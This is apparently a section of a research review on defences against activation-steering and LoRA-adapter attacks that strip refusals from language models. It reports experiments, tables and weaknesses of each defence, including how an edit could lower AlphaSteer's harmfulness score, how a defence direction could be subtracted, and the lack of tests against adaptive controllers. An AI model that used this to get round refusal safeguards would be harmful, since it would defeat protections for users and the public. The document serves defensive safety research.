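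## Tests of defences against activation edits and adapters

Besides controlling access, a developer can harden the target model, add a second edit that restores refusals, inspect adapters before loading them, or check the finished reply. Researchers have tested versions of all four, but mostly against disguised prompts, ordinary fine-tuning or fixed vectors.

Passing a test is better evidence that a defence works if the tester tried hard to beat it. In an adaptive test, the tester knows how the defence works and designs the attack to get past it. A defence that has only passed non-adaptive tests may fail once an attacker studies it.

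### Hardening the target model

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it is learning, so that it learns to behave well in spite of them. In latent adversarial training, the attack changes the model's activations instead of its prompt. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used training examples that each had a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer y′. The software first searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the harmful answer as likely as possible:

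δ* = argmin L(g(f(x) + δ), y′), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here f is the part of the model before the change, g is the part after it, L is the language-modelling loss and ε limits the size of the change. The software then leaves δ* in place and adjusts the model's weights to make the refusal more likely:

minimise L(g(f(x) + δ*), y)

Training also uses ordinary conversations, so that the model keeps answering harmless requests.

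The table shows attack success rates for Llama-3-8B. PAIR and GCG search automatically for a prompt that works, and prefilling makes the model begin its answer with compliant words.

| Attack | Original model | More refusal training | Refusal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

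The last column combines latent adversarial training with a similar method that perturbs the model's input, so the latent part may not account for all of the improvement. The combination took about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. It lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 63.8% to 61.3%, but the model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones.

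This test was partly adaptive, because PAIR and GCG keep revising their prompts against the model under attack. Sheshadri and colleagues also searched by hand and found prompts that still worked. But none of the attacks edited activations, although the training simulates such edits. The training changed activations by at most ε and only at the prompt's tokens, whereas HyperSteer and FLAS keep editing while the model writes its answer. The training may help against controllers, but these results don't measure how much.

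Gu and colleagues tested hardened models against activation edits. They took cases in which random perturbations had broken a model's refusals, perturbed the same layers again, and trained the model for only 20 steps to give its original safe answer despite the perturbation. They then blended the new weights with the old to limit loss of general ability. The table gives their results for three chat models, with attack success averaged over the weakest layer and its neighbours.

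| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Maths score before | Maths score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57% | 22% | 76% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 9% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35% | 28% | 82% | 79% |

The figures after training come from whichever layer was then the weakest, so the hardening didn't just move the weakness to another layer. However, the test used the same kind of random perturbation as the training. An edit aimed at refusals would probably do more damage, and Llama-3.1-8B improved only slightly even against random perturbations.

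An attacker might also be able to reverse a defence by subtracting the change it made to the model's activations. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests this for a defence that trains a model to have similar activations for a disguised request and its plain version. The researchers extracted a direction associated with the defence, added it to undefended models and subtracted it from defended ones. Adding it made an undefended Gemma model refuse about 34% of disguised requests and GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, refuse 53%. But the results varied between models, and the subtraction test on GPT-OSS failed an output-quality check. Developers of other hardened models could run the same test with few resources.

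Developers could also try to spread refusal over more directions, so that deleting one does less damage. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training on more varied refusal openings can do this and weaken attacks that delete the refusal direction. But spreading refusal out may not be enough. In the Llama and Qwen models that Nguyen and colleagues trained, the refusal signal built up gradually through the layers after training with written-out reasoning, but peaked partway through after preference training. Yet disguised requests succeeded 45.3% of the time against the reasoning-trained Llama model and 21.8% against the preference-trained one.

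Nguyen and colleagues wanted refusals that were spread over many components, did not reduce general ability and could be corrected with small edits. None of their three training methods achieved all of this. The last goal is also doubtful for security, because small edits may also easily corrupt such a model.

### Models that notice steering

A model that could detect edits to its activations might be able to ignore them. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained adapters that taught seven open-weight models to report an added vector and name its concept. Half of the detection examples contained a concept vector that the model had to name. The others contained random noise, no edit, or a vector whose concept didn't match the one named in the prompt.

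The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of edits for concepts it hadn't trained on and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the models raised a false alarm.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa then steered Qwen 2.5 32B with a vector meant to make it comply with harmful requests. They sent it 100 such requests at each steering strength and used phrase matching to count how many it answered.

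| Steering | Original model | Detection-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23% |
| Weakest | 2% | 34% |
| Second weakest | 4% | 37% |
| Second strongest | 13% | 49% |
| Strongest | 19% | 55% |

The detection-trained model complied more often than the original at every steering strength. Much of the gap existed before steering, because the extra training had weakened refusals, as harmless fine-tuning often does. It is less clear whether detection training also made the model more sensitive to the vector. The strongest steering raised the rate of harmful answers by 32 percentage points in the trained model and 18 in the original. But the odds of a harmful answer rose about 4-fold in the trained model and about 23-fold in the original, although the 23-fold figure depends on a single harmful answer before steering.

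Learning to detect edits did not make the model resist them, because the training rewarded it only for reporting an edit, not for cancelling its effect. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that in the later layers of Gemma 2 9B, the effects of vectors added for different concepts gradually turn towards one shared direction. Their average cosine similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 to 0.75. The model can use this direction to answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an edit, but the edit stays in the residual stream and keeps changing everything else the model writes.

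A test with factual questions gave a similar result. When the researchers steered five models towards particular wrong answers, the detection-trained versions gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Part of the difference came from garbled answers. Under the strongest steering, 55% of the original Qwen 32B's answers were garbled and so didn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained version stayed fluent and gave the intended wrong answer more often.

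The detectors also miss most vectors that point in quite different directions from the training vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was 64% or higher for vectors that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, 9% or lower for vectors computed by methods that gave quite different directions, and 0% for random directions. Fonseca Rivera and Africa reasonably count a failure to report random vectors as correct, because those vectors carry no concept. But Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals, so a harmful edit could go unreported. Vectors from a controller such as HyperSteer might also go unreported, because HyperSteer learns them from written answers rather than by averaging activations.

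Detection training also lowered Gemma's score on a maths test from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models' scores fell less. Running Gemma's adapter at 90% strength raised its score to 33.2% without reducing detection.

Even a perfect detector of activation edits would have few uses here, because a provider already knows when its own controller is running and a person with the weights can remove the detector. The detector could be more useful for auditing. If an outsider's document had reached a controller, the operator could ask the target model what concept the edit represented.

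### Corrective edits

A provider could add a second edit that pushes the target model back towards refusing, but it is hard to do this only for harmful requests. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which a refusal vector was added to Llama-3.1-8B's activations on every prompt. The model resisted every attack tested but answered only 4% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

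AlphaSteer makes the size of the correction depend on the activation:

1. The software records activations for many harmless prompts and puts them side by side in a matrix, H.
2. It finds the directions that these activations hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of HHᵀ with eigenvalues close to zero. They span what is approximately the null space of H. A matrix P keeps only the part of an activation that lies in this space, so PH ≈ 0.
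3. It records activations for harmful prompts and uses regression to find a matrix M for which MPh is close to the refusal vector r for each harmful activation h.
4. When the model runs, it replaces h with h + λMPh, where λ sets the strength.

A harmless prompt's activation has almost no component in the null space, so it barely changes. A harmful prompt's activation usually has a component there, which M turns into a shift towards refusal.

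Sheng and colleagues tested AlphaSteer with seven standard ways of disguising 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Attacks resisted, original | Attacks resisted, AlphaSteer | XSTest answered, original | XSTest answered, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 97.3% | 97.2% | 95.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7% | 98.2% | 82.0% | 79.2% |

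These are large gains with very few extra refusals, and scores on maths tests hardly changed. The weakest result was for requests written in cipher, of which Llama resisted 63%. However, the attacks weren't designed with AlphaSteer in mind, and none of them edited activations.

The equations give some idea of what would happen if a controller ran at the same time. Every harmful example has the same target, r, so the fitted matrix can only produce multiples of r. The correction then simplifies to:

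h ← h + λ(w·h)r

Here w is a fixed vector, and w·h works as a harmfulness score, near 0 for harmless prompts and near 1 for harmful ones. If a controller has already added an edit e, the result is:

h ← h + e + λ(w·h + w·e)r

The edit can therefore weaken refusal in two ways, by pointing against r and by lowering the score that sets the size of the correction. In the earlier toy example, the model refused when the projection onto the refusal direction was above 1.5, and a harmful request started at 3.0. Suppose an edit lowers the projection to 1.0 and the correction adds 2.0 times the score. If the edit leaves the score at 1, the projection returns to 3.0 and the model refuses. If the edit also lowers the score to 0.2, the correction adds only 0.4, so the projection reaches 1.4 and the model answers.

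The opposite can happen with harmless requests. If a request starts at 0.5 and the edit raises its score from 0 to 0.6, the correction takes the request to 1.7 and the model refuses. AlphaSteer's protection for harmless prompts applies to ordinary activations, and an edited activation may contain directions that are nearly absent from the activations of harmless prompts. A provider could avoid both problems by computing the score from activations without the edit. HyperSteer already saves these for the user prompt, so this would add little work.

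The closest experiment changes the harmful vector itself rather than adding a second one. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, start with a steering vector v₀ and search for a new vector v of the same length that minimises:

‖z_v(x) − z_{v₀}(x)‖² + λ‖z_v(x′) − z_0(x′)‖²

Here z is the activation at a later layer, z_0 is that activation without steering, x is a harmless prompt, and x′ is a harmful one. The first term preserves the vector's intended effect on harmless prompts. The second makes the model process harmful prompts as it would without steering. The search takes minutes and uses 32 prompts of each kind.

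On Qwen2.5-7B, a steering vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) raised the attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. The new vector returned the rate to around the unsteered level or below while keeping the intended effect. Removing the refusal direction from the original vector restored only part of the lost safety. The test used plain harmful requests rather than attacks adapted to the defence.

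The same method can make a refusal vector more selective but less effective against attacks. An ordinary refusal vector lowered Qwen's attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also cut full answers to harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. Optimising the vector raised full answers to 61.3%, but it also raised attack success to 27.5%, reversing nearly three quarters of the original reduction.

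Aravindan and colleagues leave open whether optimised vectors still work when combined. They also have to repeat the search for every vector, which suits a fixed set of edits but not a controller that makes a new edit for each request. A developer could instead add the second term to the controller's training loss. HyperSteer's training barely penalises edits that push the model away from refusal, but this term would do so directly. It would require harmful prompts in the training data, but that could be worthwhile.

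### A hypernetwork that restores refusals

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypernetwork to protect models that have lost refusals through fine-tuning. It runs 50 ordinary prompts through the fine-tuned model and averages the activations at each layer. From these averages, the hypernetwork generates the weights of a small side network, about 3% to 4% the size of the target model. For each user prompt, the side network computes a harmfulness score from the target model's activations. Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the rest go to the fine-tuned model.

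HyperSafe therefore doesn't repair the model's own refusals. It adds a prompt filter made for that particular model.

The researchers tested it on 12 fine-tuned versions each of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B, none of which were fine-tuned on a dataset used to train the hypernetwork. Without the filter, these models gave harmful answers to between 19% and 31% of requests on average, depending on the base model and test set. With it, the averages were 0.1% or lower, and the highest rate for any single fine-tuned model was 0.7%. The filter reduced average task performance from 69.3% to 68.5% on Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% on Qwen.

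Prompts that pass the filter reach an unchanged model, so any lost accuracy should come from false refusals. Some losses were larger than the averages. On a news classification task, one Llama model's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, which suggests that the filter refused about 4% of harmless prompts. The harmful requests in these tests were plain ones that weren't written to get around the filter.

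A provider could treat each adapter from a controller as another fine-tuned model and generate a side network for it. As with re-testing refusals, the extra computation makes sense only for adapters that stay in use for a while. If the controller edits activations instead, the side network would read activations that the edit had already changed. Reading them before the edit would avoid this, as with AlphaSteer.

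### Inspecting adapters

An adapter's weights can be examined without running the model. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, split each weight change into simple components:

BA = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on, called the spectrum, give the size of each component, and the vectors u and v give its direction. Paul made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, including ten from ordinary fine-tuning, eight trained to prefer harmful answers, six trained to prefer unhelpful ones and ten built from steering vectors.

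A simple classifier separated the ordinary adapters from the altered ones without a mistake. It relied mostly on the directions, which were far more informative than the sizes. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the share of harmful requests the model answered. The model answered an average of 26.6% of these requests with the adapters trained on harmful preferences and 11.2% with the ordinary ones.

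These results are promising, but the main comparison tested only 11 adapters, so even with no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as about 24%. The correlation mostly reflects the gap between ordinary and altered adapters, not finer differences in how harmful they were. Paul used one small model and made every adapter deliberately, without trying to hide anything from the classifier.

The method also failed when the adapters came from a different process. A classifier trained on preference-trained adapters scored every adapter built from a steering vector as healthier than every preference-trained one. However, the steering adapters produced only gibberish, so working ones might score differently. A controller's adapters come from another process again, so the classifier could misclassify them too.

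Evidence from image generators (*LoRango*, 2026) also suggests that inspecting adapters one at a time can miss risks that arise only when the adapters are combined.

### Checking the reply

An output classifier is a separate model that reads the target model's reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. This defence is attractive against controllers because an activation edit to the target model can't change the classifier's computation, though the edit can still change the text that the classifier reads.

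Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier, marked 99.4% of the gibberish from Paul's broken adapters as unsafe, while GPT-4o found nothing harmful in 300 replies. Blocking gibberish does no harm, but counting it as a success would overstate the classifier's performance. The classifier also missed three harmful replies from the adapter with the most training on harmful preferences. In two of them, the model declined the request and then offered other help towards the same goal.

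Larger classifiers also miss harmful text. Aliev and colleagues found that Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, missed 6.5% of harmful prompts in AdvBench, 6.7% in HEx-PHI and 53.6% in BeaverTails. Its miss rates for finished replies may be higher or lower.

The difference between those rates would matter for a steered model. In Xiong and colleagues' experiment, a compliance vector made Llama-3-8B answer 38.5% of harmful requests, compared with 2% without steering. If a classifier missed 6.5% of the harmful replies, users would receive harmful answers to about 2.5% of these requests, close to the rate without steering. If it missed 53.6%, the share would be about 21%.

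The main drawbacks are extra computation and false refusals. Llama Guard 4 is larger than many of the target models in these experiments, and it has to process every exchange separately. The provider must either hold each reply until the check finishes or risk showing part of a harmful one. False refusals add up because most requests are harmless. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the others, it will block about ten harmless replies for every harmful one. A miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false-refusal rate at the same threshold.

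An adaptive test would let the attacker use the controller to steer the target model's writing, for example towards a style the classifier handles badly. It would also need a judge other than the classifier under test.

### Defences in each access setting

In the open-weights setting, only changes to the model itself can hinder a harmful edit, and further fine-tuning may undo those changes. In the hosted and outsider settings, a provider can also run defences as separate software.

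| Defence | Where it could help | Closest test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training | All three settings | Prompt attacks, partly adaptive |
| Training with random perturbations | All three settings | Random activation edits |
| Steering detection | Audits in the outsider setting | Fixed vectors, with no gain in resistance |
| AlphaSteer | Hosted and outsider settings | Disguised prompts |
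| OPIUM | Hosted setting with a fixed menu | Fixed vectors and plain requests |
| HyperSafe | Hosted and outsider settings | Fine-tuned models and plain requests |
| Adapter inspection | Hosted and outsider settings | 38 adapters for one small model |
| Output classifiers | Hosted and outsider settings | Harmful prompts and gibberish from broken adapters |

Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences against a learned controller. Testers would need to retrain the controller after adding the defence. A controller trained on the original model might fail simply because the target model had changed, which would make the defence look stronger than it is. HyperSteer and FLAS learn by backpropagating errors through the target model, so retraining them on a hardened model would partly adapt them to the defence, even if every training concept were harmless.
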